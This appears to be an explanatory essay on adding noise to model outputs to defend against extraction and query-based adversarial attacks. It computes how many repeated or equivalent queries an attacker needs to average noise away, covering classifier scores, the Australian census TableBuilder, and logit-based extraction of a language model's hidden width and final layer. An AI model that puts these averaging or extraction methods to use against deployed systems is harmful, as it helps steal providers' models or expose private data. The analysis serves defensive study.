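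The evidence for the defence therefore comes from experiments. On a set of bird photos, the most accurate copy reached 71.3% accuracy without a defence and 55.6% with ModelGuard-S. Returning only the top label lowered this slightly further, to 53.3%, but it withholds all the scores.

Chen and colleagues cite the theorem to support a different defence, QUEEN, which alters a model's outputs so that training on them pushes a copy in the wrong direction. But the inequality holds with any defence or none, and the paper doesn't calculate how much uncertainty QUEEN leaves. On CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, a copy trained directly on the altered outputs reached 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing. When the attacker first estimated the clean predictions, the copy reached 84.2%, compared with 87.4% without a defence.

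### Seven queries or ninety-nine

Neither *Bits Leaked per Query* nor *ModelGuard* applies its bound to repeated Gaussian answers, so the comparison below is a new calculation. Suppose the dog score has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the attacker wants a mean squared error of 0.01.

Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 takes at least ½ log₂(100) = 3.32 bits. One answer leaks half a bit, and counting that amount for every query gives a minimum of 3.32/0.5 = 6.64, or 7 queries. The Bayes risk after M queries is 1/(M + 1) in this case, so reaching 0.01 takes exactly 99 queries.

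Both numbers are valid lower bounds, but 7 is far too low because repeats of one input overlap in what they reveal. The first answer reduces the variance from 1 to 1/2 and leaks 0.5 bits. The second reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3 and adds only 0.29 bits. By the 99th answer, the attacker already knows the score well, but the noise is as large as ever, so that answer adds just 0.007 bits. The total is

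I(all M answers; score) = ½ log₂(1 + M)

which grows like log M, while multiplying up assumes M/2.

| Repeats M | Total information (bits) | Multiplied-up information (bits) | Actual least squared error | Least error implied by multiplying up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 7.5 | 0.063 | 0.00003 |
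| 99 | 3.32 | 49.5 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

The gap widens as the target gets stricter. For a squared error of 0.0001, assuming that every answer leaks as much as the first gives 14 queries, but the exact number is 9,999. The overlap between answers matters less while the attacker still knows very little. If the noise variance were 100, ten answers would leak 0.069 bits, close to the 0.072 bits from ten times the first answer's leak.

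Seven queries would be enough with an interface that, unlike plain repetition, let the attacker ask after each answer for the remaining error scaled back up to variance 1, plus fresh noise of variance 1. Each answer would then leak a full half bit and halve the variance of the unscaled error, which would fall to 1/128 after seven queries. A bound that uses only the bits leaked per answer must also hold for this interface, so it can't exceed 7.

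The conditional-entropy bound avoids the problem if Ŷ stands for all M answers together. For one score, the entropy that remains is

h = ½ log₂(2πe / (M/σ² + 1/ρ²))

Putting this into the inequality with d = 1 cancels the factor 2πe and leaves

squared error ≥ 1/(M/σ² + 1/ρ²)

This is exactly the Bayes risk, because the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian, the case in which the inequality becomes an equality. It again gives M = 99. The result per score is the same with K independent logits. Letting the prior flatten gives Caliber's bound, as before.

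The squared-error bound is therefore better for a provider that returns Gaussian scores and is concerned about repeated queries, because it is simpler and exact. Multiplying the most each answer can leak by the number of queries is more useful when the output has another form or the attacker can change the input. For example, an API that returns one of 100 labels can leak at most log₂(100) = 6.64 bits per answer. Learning 100 independent logits, each with prior variance 1, to a squared error of 0.01 each takes at least 332 bits, and therefore at least 50 queries. This minimum holds for any choice of inputs, adaptive or not, and for any rule that turns logits into labels. The attacker may need far more queries than this.

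## Output noise against attacks that need very small score differences

The bounds so far concern how closely an attacker can learn a score, but some attackers care only about how the score changes when the input changes slightly. They want to alter a photo so that the classifier picks the wrong class but a person notices nothing, and they use small changes in the scores to find which alterations help. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) made an early attempt to calculate how many extra queries such an attacker needs because of the noise. They were right that very little noise can hide these changes, but their claim that no realistic number of repeats is enough above a certain noise level depends on a poor choice of estimator.

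### A signal smaller than the noise

In this defence, the provider adds fresh Gaussian noise to the softmax probabilities, whereas Caliber adds it to the logits. Noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 is small on this scale and would barely change the dog's probability of 0.244 in the cat example. Aithal and Li found that noise of up to 0.02 hardly reduced the accuracy of three image classifiers: small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and Inception-V3, a larger network for ImageNet photos.

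The attacker picks a random pattern of pixel changes and queries the photo twice, once with a tiny amount of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two scores for one class, Δ, shows whether the pattern raises or lowers that score. Subtracting the scores cancels almost everything they have in common, but not the noise, which is independent in each answer. The variances add, so if the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in Δ has a standard deviation of √2·σ.

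On CIFAR-10, the mean size of Δ was 2×10⁻⁴. With σ = 0.01, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0141, which is 71 times the mean size of Δ, so a single pair of answers gives the correct sign only 50.6% of the time. The mean was smaller for the other models, at 5×10⁻⁶ for MNIST and 5×10⁻⁸ for Inception-V3. Adding more of the pattern would increase Δ but give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the original photo. An earlier paper, *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), reported that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 stopped attacks of this kind without affecting accuracy.

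### Repeats needed to learn a sign

Suppose the attacker wants only the sign of Δ and queries each of the two inputs M times. The difference between the two averages has mean Δ and variance 2σ²/M, so it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−|Δ|√M/(√2·σ)). Setting this equal to ε and solving for M gives

M = 2σ²(Φ⁻¹(ε))²/Δ²

where Φ⁻¹(ε) is the point on the bell curve with area ε to its left, −0.52 for ε = 0.3 and −2.33 for ε = 0.01. With M = 1, the chance of a correct sign is the same expression that Wang and colleagues use for the chance that noise leaves two classes in the right order.

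No other method can guarantee the same error with fewer repeats. To see why, give the attacker some help. Suppose the attacker knows that the clean scores are m + Δ/2 and m − Δ/2 and only has to work out which input has the higher one. This is a two-point test, a choice between two fully specified possibilities, and the best method is to pick the one that makes the observed answers more probable. If ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the averages at the two inputs and Δ is positive, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

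MΔ(ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)/σ²

So the best choice is always the input with the higher average, which the attacker can find without the help. An attacker who stops as soon as the evidence favours one sign strongly enough can use about 38% fewer repeats on average at ε = 0.3, but the number needed still depends on σ²/Δ² in the same way.

The counts below are a new calculation that applies this formula to the differences Aithal and Li measured, with σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.3. Aithal and Li don't use the formula themselves.

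| Model | Mean difference | Median difference | Repeats at each input, for the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 2×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁸ | about 1,400 |
| MNIST network | 5×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²¹ | 2.2 million |
| Inception-V3 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 4×10⁻⁹ | 22 billion |

The total number of queries is twice the number in the last column, and reducing the error from 30% to 1% takes about 20 times as many queries. The medians are far below the means because a few patterns change the score a lot and most hardly change it. Finding just the sign of a difference equal to the CIFAR-10 median would take 61 billion repeats.

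### Where the claim of "no realistic number" comes from

Theorem 3 in Aithal and Li's paper gives a different count for the same task:

M = (2σ²/F²) · (Φ⁻¹(ε) / (exp(2σ²/F² − aβ) − 1))²

Here F is the clean score, β is how much of the pattern the attacker adds or subtracts, and a is the slope, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two clean scores, divided by β. For small differences, aβ is close to Δ/F, so the theorem reduces to the sign formula when the noise is very small. As σ grows and 2σ²/F² approaches aβ, the bracket's denominator approaches zero and M grows without limit. Beyond that point, the condition behind the formula has no solution, although the formula still gives a positive number because the bracket is squared.

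The next table compares the two formulas for CIFAR-10, using the paper's values of F = 0.001, β = 0.001, a = 1 and ε = 0.3. A slope of 1 corresponds to Δ = 10⁻⁶. The measured mean difference implies a slope of about 200.

| Noise σ | Repeats by the sign formula | Repeats by Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 55 | 86 |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 220 | 5,500 |
| 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 270 | 260,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5,500 | no valid number |

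The proof in Appendix D assumes a particular estimator, in which the attacker takes the logarithm of the ratio of each pair of noisy scores, averages these logarithms, subtracts a correction of 2σ²/F², and divides by β.

Averaging the logarithms of a noisy score gives a result that is too low, because an error that lowers the score changes its logarithm more than an equally large error that raises it. With F = 0.001 and σ = 10⁻⁴, this bias is about 0.005, five times the log ratio of 0.001 that the attacker is trying to measure. But the bias is almost the same at both inputs, so it nearly cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from the other.

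The error comes from the correction, which equals 0.02 in this example, 20 times the true log ratio, and doesn't shrink as M grows. With more repeats, the estimated slope settles near −19 although the true slope is 1, and the attacker becomes more confident in the wrong sign.

Aithal and Li derive the correction by treating the ratio of noise factors as Gaussian and then replacing eˣ with 1 + x. This drops squared terms that are as large as the correction. If they had kept those terms, the attacker would need to add σ²/F² under their Gaussian model rather than subtract 2σ²/F². The actual ratio of two noisy scores needs almost no correction.

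The same appendix describes a better estimator, which averages the scores at each input before taking the logarithm of their ratio. When both averages are positive, the estimate has the same sign as ȳ₁ − ȳ₂, so testing its sign is equivalent to the optimal test. Aithal and Li argue that the two estimators need similar numbers of repeats, but their proof requires σ² to be much smaller than βF². For these CIFAR-10 values, σ would have to be far below 3×10⁻⁵, where the correction hardly matters.

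Their claim that no realistic number of repeats works for σ ≥ 10⁻⁴ therefore does not apply to all estimators. At σ = 10⁻⁴ and a slope of 1, the optimal test needs 5,500 repeats at each input for CIFAR-10, 34,000 for MNIST and about 610 million for Inception-V3, and only the last is clearly impractical. The safe rule for an attacker is to average on the scale where the provider added the noise, which is probabilities here but logits or log-probabilities with Caliber.

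Aithal and Li also tested repetition. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 repeats raised one attack's success rate from 20% to 30% at σ = 0.01, and from 42% to 54% at σ = 10⁻⁴. The attacker averaged slope estimates rather than scores, so these modest gains don't show what the best estimator could do. The noise was also no longer purely additive, because the researchers dropped the minus sign from any negative score to avoid negative probabilities. With F = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, that affects 46% of answers, and even the best estimator would need roughly 50 times as many repeats as with the raw noisy scores.

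### Errors that average out over many steps

Both formulas give how many queries it takes to learn one sign, but an attack can succeed without getting every sign right. It changes the photo in many small steps, and later steps can make up for one that goes the wrong way. After n steps, the expected progress is proportional to n, while the accumulated noise is proportional to √n.

Aithal and Li's own Theorem 2 uses this fact. Under heavy noise, the number of steps the whole attack needs, with a failure probability of ε, is close to

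(Φ⁻¹(ε))²/SNR, where SNR = Δ²/(2σ²)

Substituting the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives exactly the M of the sign formula. The whole attack therefore takes about as many steps as the attacker would need repeats to learn one sign, and each step uses a single pair of queries.

Suppose an attack on the CIFAR-10 network takes 500 steps without noise, and the provider then adds noise with σ = 0.01. Learning each sign with a 1% error rate would take 27,000 repeats per step, or 13.5 million pairs of queries in total. By the full formula behind Theorem 2, an attacker who instead accepts wrong signs needs about 28,000 pairs, 56 times as many as without noise.

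The paper instead reports that this noise multiplies the length of the CIFAR-10 attack by about 5,000. The parameters it uses imply that the attack takes five steps without noise. Heavy noise sets a nearly fixed minimum number of steps, so the multiplier is large for a short attack and much smaller for a long one. Aithal and Li nevertheless apply the five-step multiplier to real attacks that take 1,000 or more queries, which gives their totals of 10⁶ to 10¹⁵. Without this mistake, the same theorem gives about 43 million steps for MNIST and 430 billion for Inception-V3, so the noise remains a serious obstacle for those models.

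Even these numbers are rough. Theorem 2 assumes that the attack follows one fixed path, so noise can only change its speed. In a real photo, noisy steps also change pixels in useless directions, and in the experiments the successfully attacked photos had several times as much distortion at σ = 0.01 as without noise. But the mean difference understates the attacker's signal, because the few patterns with large differences account for most of the attack's progress. On CIFAR-10 the root mean square difference was about 0.001, five times the mean.

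An attacker can also average over more patterns at each step instead of repeating the same ones. Aithal and Li doubled the number of queries per step from 50 to 100, and the success rate of one ImageNet attack fell from 20% to 16%. But doubling is a small increase when averaging out the noise takes many times as many queries.

### The precision an attacker needs

Other papers also report that averaging works against fresh noise and that the number of queries it needs depends on the size of the signal. *Output Randomization* (2021) notes that averaging reduces the variance of a slope estimate only in proportion to the number of queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies noise inside the network and finds that robustness depends partly on the ratio between the defence's noise and the attacker's changes to the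 input.

A provider can add noise only where attackers need precise scores. Aithal and Li (2022) did this in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* by adding noise when the top probability was below 0.3, because attacks often have to pass through inputs where the model is this uncertain. On ImageNet models, they report that logit noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced attack success to almost zero and lowered accuracy by around 1 percent.

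Independent tests were less favourable. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested this defence with a noise standard deviation of 1 and allowed attackers 1,000 queries per photo. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of one slope-estimating attack from 83% to 13%. It cut the success rate of an attack that replaces whole pixels only from 80% to 69%, probably because larger changes to the photo produce larger score differences.

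Javeri and colleagues propose replacing random noise with a deterministic distortion that steers the attacker's slope estimates in the wrong direction. As with input-fixed noise, averaging responses to identical queries can't remove the error. An attacker can still look for patterns in the distortion, and the defence reduced the success of such attacks without stopping them.

These attacks also need more precision than copying does. With σ = 0.01 on each probability, one answer has a standard error of 0.01. Reducing that to 0.001 takes 100 repeats, by the squared-error bound, while learning the sign of the mean MNIST difference with 30% error takes 2.2 million at each input. One answer per input may be enough for someone training a surrogate, since it still shows that the model gives the cat photo about a 24% probability of being a dog. The millions or billions of queries in this section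 therefore aren't evidence that the same noise would prevent copying.

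## The Australian census TableBuilder: bounded noise tied to the query

All the query counts so far assume fresh noise for each query. Statistical offices also have to hide exact numbers from people who ask repeatedly, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics did this by adding the same noise each time a request is repeated. In August 2009, it released Census TableBuilder, an online tool that counts how many people have each combination of characteristics a user chooses, such as suburb, age and sex. Marley and Leaver (2011), in *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables*, explain that the bureau designed the noise to withstand repeated requests for the same table. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, showed how to average the noise away without repeating a request.

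### Why the noise depends on the people counted

Exact counts can reveal personal information. Asghar's blog post *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* gives a fictional table for the Sydney suburb of Redfern, with 31 men aged 60–69 and 3 aged 70–79. A count as small as 3 can help someone who knows one of the older men work out his other census answers. TableBuilder could return 0 for every count up to 3, but a user could then ask for men aged 60–79, get 34, and subtract 31 to recover the hidden 3.

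Fresh noise on every count would prevent this subtraction but allow averaging, so TableBuilder gives the same noise whenever it counts the same people. Asghar and Kaafar model the algorithm in four steps:

1. Find everyone who matches the query and count them. Call the count n.
2. If n is at or below a threshold, return 0.
3. If an earlier query matched exactly the same people, return n plus the noise from that query.
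4. Otherwise, draw a whole number between −r and r, all equally likely, store it, and return n plus that number.

The threshold is at least r, so noise can never reduce a count above it to 0. The noise has variance σ² = r(r + 1)/3, which is 2 for r = 2. The real system gives each person a numerical key, combines the keys of everyone counted, and uses the result to pick a value from a fixed table of noise, without storing past queries.

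This is a form of input-fixed noise that also stays the same when the query is reworded. In Asghar and Kaafar's example dataset of six people, the three who live in Redfern are also the only three in their twenties. "How many people live in Redfern?" and "How many people are aged 20–29?" therefore get the same noise.

### Finding the size of the noise

Asghar and Kaafar's first attack finds r when the provider keeps it secret. The attacker picks a group, such as people in one occupation, and asks for the number of men, the number of women and the total. The sum of the first two counts differs from the total by e₁ + e₂ − e₃, where each e is the noise on one count, so the mismatch lies between −3r and 3r. After trying many groups, the attacker takes the largest absolute mismatch, divides it by 3 and rounds up.

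This gives the right r as soon as one mismatch is larger than 3(r − 1). Of the (2r + 1)³ equally likely combinations of three noise values, 20 produce such a mismatch. With g groups, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − 20/(2r + 1)³)^g

For r = 5, the probability of finding r with 200 groups is 95.2%. For r = 10, it is 88.5% with 1,000 groups, which Asghar and Kaafar round to 0.90. They count each group as one query because one table contains all three numbers, so these attacks use 600 and 3,000 noisy counts. The news site iTnews, in *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, misreported the 95% figure as the chance of recovering the answers themselves. Asghar and Kaafar recommend publishing r, since attackers can find it easily and honest users need it to judge how accurate their tables are.

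### Different questions with the same answer

The second attack removes the noise. Suppose the attacker wants the total number of men in Asghar's Redfern table. The true total is 301. Repeating the query would return the same noisy total, so the attacker divides the age groups into two sets, asks for the total in each and adds the two answers. The table shows what three such splits might return with r = 2.

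| Split by age | True counts | Noisy answers | Sum of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–59 and 60–79 | 267 and 34 | 268 and 32 | 300 |
| 10–49 and 50–79 | 167 and 134 | 169 and 135 | 304 |
| 10–19 and 20–79 | 90 and 211 | 88 and 211 | 299 |

The three sums average 301. Each set contains different people, so each answer has its own noise, but the true sum is always 301. The splits are equivalent queries, meaning different questions with the same true answer. Unlike near-duplicates, they add no error beyond the noise.

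You can split *a* categories into two sets in 2^(*a*−1) − 1 ways, so Redfern's seven age groups can be split in 63 ways. If the tool suppresses counts up to 3, two of these splits are useless because one side contains only a suppressed age group, which leaves 61.

Each split gives a fresh reading of the same total. Each reading is a sum containing two noise values, so the average over M splits has variance 2σ²/M. The true total is a whole number, so the attacker can recover it by rounding the average whenever the error is below 0.5. With r = 2 and 61 splits, the standard error is 0.26 and the rounded total is right about 95% of the time.

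Tying the noise to the people counted increases the number of answers an attacker needs by a constant factor of four, for the same precision. M splits take 2M answers. If the tool used fresh noise, averaging 2M direct answers would give a variance of σ²/(2M), a quarter of the variance from the splits. Asghar and Kaafar conclude that such rules "only marginally impede" averaging attacks.

To recover one small count, the attacker finds two totals, one with the target category and one without it. For men aged 70–79 in Redfern, the totals are 301 and 298, and the difference is the suppressed 3. The attack requires no prior knowledge about anyone in the data. In simulations, it took nine unsuppressed categories to recover a total with a success rate above 90% for r up to 5, and eleven for r = 10. An attacker with too few categories can split the same people by another characteristic.

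### What the attack recovered

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar attacked an interface built on the TableBuilder algorithm instead of the real census. It used r = 2 and suppressed counts up to 4. Their synthetic dataset had 600,000 rows and a column with 107 possible values. Of these, 56 never occurred and 6 occurred between one and four times.

With 50 splits per value (100 answers), the attack recovered 103 of the 107 counts. With 200 splits (400 answers), it recovered all 107, which distinguished the 56 true zeros from the 6 suppressed counts.

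They also tried to recover the number of people of each age in a 32,561-person extract from the 1994 US census. The table gives the share of the 111 ages for which the attack found the exact count, averaged over 100 runs.

| Answers per age | r = 2 (variance 2) | r = 3 (variance 4) | r = 5 (variance 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.0% | 80.9% | 63.3% |
| 200 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 79.3% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.1% | 88.4% |
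| 500 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.4% |

Reaching a success rate of about 93% takes 100 answers at variance 2, 200 at variance 4 and 500 at variance 10. The number of answers needed rises in proportion to the variance, as it does for plain averaging of fresh noise.

### The bureau's response

A spokesperson told iTnews that the bureau had worked with the researchers since early 2017 and had already addressed the vulnerability. It had reduced the detail available in some versions of the tool, tightened the terms of use and was regularly monitoring logs. The spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone's privacy had suffered. Asghar and Kaafar report that the bureau also told them it planned to cap the number of queries per user.

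In *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019), the bureau called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It argued that nobody could reconstruct the entire census from TableBuilder because the tool doesn't contain the entire census, and that the attacks didn't account for safeguards such as registration. A month later, in *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019), it said it had taken measures against the "theoretical vulnerability" and hadn't disclosed all its safeguards to the researchers.

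The noise was still in use three years later. The bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment TableBuilder* (2022) lists it alongside registration, a ban on combining certain variables, and audits that can lead to a user losing access. The assessment doesn't mention a cap on queries.

These safeguards make an attack riskier for a registered user, but they don't make averaging less effective. They also work only if the bureau recognises an attack. Asghar and Kaafar doubt it can do so reliably, because an attacker can mix the splits with ordinary requests or divide the categories into three sets instead of two. A cap would avoid this problem but would have to be very low, since 100 answers per value were enough to recover most counts at r = 2.

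Changing how the tool adds noise also has drawbacks. If it calculated each total by adding up the noisy cells, different splits would no longer add fresh noise, but a total over 107 cells at r = 2 would have a typical error of about 15. Diffix, another system for answering questions about private data, adds a separate fixed noise value for each condition in a query. In the Redfern example, the noise for the condition "lives in Redfern" would stay the same across all age splits, so averaging wouldn't remove it. This makes every answer noisier, and Asghar and Kaafar cite a later attack that gets around the fixed noise.

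### How the shape of the noise affects the cost

TableBuilder's answers are never off by more than r. This bound is convenient for honest users, but it makes the noise easier to remove than Gaussian noise with the same variance.

Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about the true value with a quantity called Fisher information. If the true value is z and the noise has density f, an answer y has density f(y − z). Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the logarithm of this density changes with z:

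I = E[(d/dz log f(y − z))²]

When I is small, the observed answers are almost equally likely under slightly different values of z, so they do little to distinguish those values. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimator of z, meaning one whose average is z, has variance of at least 1/(M·I) when it uses M independent answers.

For Gaussian noise, I = 1/σ², so the limit is σ²/M, which is the variance of the plain average. Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe (2012), in *Gaussian Assumption*, prove that any other noise with the same variance has more Fisher information. *Statistical Meaning of Mean Functions* (2019) derives this result for a single score from the Cramér–Rao inequality. One noisy answer is an unbiased estimate with variance σ², whatever the shape of the noise, so the limit 1/I can't exceed σ².

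Plain averaging therefore works equally well against every shape of noise with a given variance. When the noise isn't Gaussian, an attacker with many answers can often do better than averaging. Gaussian noise, which Caliber uses, takes the most answers to remove for a given variance.

Delmas and Abeida (2026), in *The Gaussian data assumption does not always lead to the largest Cramér-Rao bound*, prove this result only for noise that is symmetric about its mean, when the mean is the quantity to be learned and the shape of the noise has no other unknown parameter. An attacker recovering a score from symmetric noise of a known shape meets these conditions. They don't cover learning the variance of the noise, which other noise shapes can make much harder than Gaussian noise does.

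#### Laplace noise and the median

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), with a sharp peak at zero and a variance of σ² = 2b². The log density has slope ±1/b everywhere except at the peak, so the Fisher information per answer is I = 1/b² = 2/σ², twice the Gaussian value. When M is large, the median of M answers has a variance close to σ²/(2M), so an attacker who uses the median needs about half as many answers as one who uses the average. The saving is smaller when M is small. For example, the median needs about 15 answers to match the average of 20.

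*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses part of this advantage. Its attacker tests whether the noise is Laplace or Gaussian and, if it is Laplace, uses the median to judge when there are enough answers. The final estimate is still the plain average, so the attacker loses the rest of the advantage.

#### Uniform noise and the midrange

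Continuous uniform noise between −r and r is easier still to remove, because it has hard edges. The true value can't be more than r above the lowest answer or more than r below the highest. The midrange, the point halfway between the lowest and highest answers, has variance

2r²/((M + 1)(M + 2))

compared with r²/(3M) for the average. With r = 1 and M = 20, the midrange has a variance of 2/462 = 0.0043 and the average has a variance of 1/60 = 0.0167. The average would need 77 answers to do as well. The Cramér–Rao limit doesn't apply here because the density drops abruptly to zero at the edges.

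For noise with the same variance in every column and an intensity of v = 1, the numbers of answers needed are:

| Accepted error v_use | Gaussian noise, average | Laplace noise, median | Uniform noise, midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | about 15 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 61 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 535 | 76 |

Whole-number noise also has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a tool with r = 2 added fresh noise to each answer, and an attacker repeating a query saw 17 and 21. The true count would have to be 19, because no other number is within 2 of both. Twenty answers include both extremes, and so reveal the count, about 98% of the time, while rounding their average gives the right count about 87% of the time.

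TableBuilder's method chooses the noise distribution with the highest entropy that has mean zero, takes only the permitted values and stays within a variance limit. If the permitted values run from −r to r and the variance limit is loose enough, the noise is uniform. With only a variance limit, the continuous distribution with the highest entropy is Gaussian, which has no edges. The guarantee that no answer is off by more than r therefore creates the edges that an attacker can exploit.

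### Scaling the noise to the number of queries

Asghar and Kaafar show that their attack eventually defeats any independent, mean-zero noise with a fixed bound. If the noise stays within ±c and the attacker collects t answers through splits, the variance of the estimated total is at most 4c²/t. To keep the attacker uncertain, c has to grow in proportion to √t. They therefore prefer to set a limit on the number of queries and scale the noise to that limit.

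Honest users get the extra noise too. The provider has to multiply the variance by M to keep the original uncertainty for an attacker who averages M fresh answers. If a count has noise with variance 2 and the provider allows 100 fresh answers, the variance has to rise to 200, which gives a typical error of 14. That error hardly matters for the largest count in the synthetic data, 44,865, but it makes a count of 12 useless. For a classifier with v = 1 at the median margin, scaling the noise for 20 queries raises the chance that the runner-up outscores the top class from 24% to 44%, even for a customer who asks only once.

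Differential privacy is a formal way of limiting what all the answers together reveal about any one person. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible outputs,

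Pr[A(X) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ R] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. For a single count, Gaussian noise achieves this if σ is at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, or about 9.7 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each answer uses up part of the total ε allowed, called the privacy budget. Answering t queries within a fixed budget again requires noise that grows roughly as √t.

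A provider that applies the same budget to every answer without limiting the total gets no lasting protection. Li and colleagues attacked logistic regression models defended in this way. They repeated queries, averaged the answers and solved for the models' parameters. Across three datasets, their measure of similarity between the copied and original models rose from 0.61–0.67 with 1,000 queries to 0.88 with 20,000.

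Bailie and Chien (2019), two methodologists at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, wrote in *ABS perturbation methodology through the lens of differential privacy* that TableBuilder and differential privacy both protect published totals by adding noise. In March 2019, the bureau said that it was assessing differential privacy, but that experts disagreed about whether it could strike the right balance between usefulness and privacy.

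## Keyed noise on language-model logits

Like TableBuilder's noise, keyed noise on a model's logits is the same for every exact repeat of a prompt, so averaging repeats doesn't reduce it. But the noise is independent across different prompts, and the answers to those prompts are closely related because the model computes tens of thousands of logits from a few thousand hidden numbers. An attacker can use that relationship to remove most of the noise without repeating a prompt.

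### What exact repeats reveal

The second part of Caliber's Proposition 2 covers input-fixed noise, where M repeats of a query return identical logits. Averaging them therefore leaves the noise intensity at v, however large M is. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a copy trained on 16 repeats of every photo did no better than one trained on single answers.

The attacker therefore needs near-duplicates, and v/v_use of them would be enough if the model gave exactly the same clean logits for all. Real near-duplicates shift the logits a little, unlike TableBuilder's age splits. Shifts that vary at random from one near-duplicate to the next average out along with the noise. A shift b that they all share doesn't, and the squared error per score is then

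σ²/M + b²

The Caliber paper doesn't include this formula. With σ = S = 3.53 and v_use = 0.05, it gives the following counts.

| Shift b shared by all near-duplicates | Near-duplicates needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
| 0.79 or more | no number is enough |

*ADS-C* (2026) describes another defence that avoids fresh randomness. It alters a classifier's outputs to spoil them as training data, and computes each alteration from the clean logits and a fixed set of stand-in student models. One drawback, according to the paper, is that an input that gets a wrong label once gets it every time, so an honest customer can't fix the error by asking again.

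Input-fixed noise also needs a secret, since anyone who could calculate the noise could subtract it. Boyle and colleagues use BLAKE3, a standard cryptographic hash function, in a mode that requires a key. This protects against repeated queries only until someone breaks the function or obtains the key. In some tests they stretched BLAKE3's output with the random-number generator of numpy, a Python library. That generator is fine for an experiment but isn't designed to resist attack, so a provider would need to use cryptographic functions at every step.

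### How logits reveal a model's width

Boyle and colleagues designed their noise to protect the model's hidden width h, the number of values in the hidden state. The final layer, which turns the hidden state into logits, is a matrix with K rows and h columns. Mistral-7B, an open language model, has h = 4,096 and K = 32,000.

Suppose a tiny model has one hidden number, a, and multiplies it by 3, 2, 1 and −2 to get the logits for cat, dog, fox and truck. When a = 1, the logits are 3, 2, 1 and −2, and when a = 2, they are 6, 4, 2 and −4. The model can never return 3, 3, 1 and −2, because all its possible lists of logits lie on one line in a four-dimensional space. Similarly, every list that Mistral-7B can produce lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. Mathematicians call a table of such lists low-rank.

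Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure the width of commercial models. They sent more than h random prompts and stacked the resulting lists of logits in a table. Singular value decomposition splits the table into independent directions and gives the size of each, called its singular value. Beyond the h-th direction, only rounding errors remain, so the singular values drop sharply, and the position of the drop gives the width. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

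The same calculation recovers the final layer, up to an unknown h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same weakness, discovered independently, and estimates the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

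Carlini and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of noise as a defence. They added Gaussian noise to logits they had already recovered and measured how much less accurately they could then extract the final layer. Their noise stayed the same for repeats of a prompt, so the idea of input-fixed noise on language-model logits predates Boyle and colleagues' paper. Rounding a model's weights didn't hinder the attack, which found Llama-7B's width in the same number of queries with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

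### Choosing the seed

Boyle and colleagues took their idea from text watermarking, in which a provider shifts the logits in a secret pattern so that it can later recognise the model's text. A well-known watermark calculates the pattern from the last few tokens. They chose not to seed their noise this way because an attacker could end thousands of different prompts with the same few tokens, and every answer would then contain the same noise vector. Adding one fixed vector to every row of the table adds at most one dimension, so the attacker can still find the width. The attacker can also subtract one answer from another, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the two prompts' clean logits.

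They instead seed the noise with the model's last hidden state, which depends on the whole prompt. An attacker would have to find different prompts with identical hidden states to get the same noise twice. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a standard language model's initial weights are random, two different prompts have different last hidden states with probability 1, even after training. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no match.

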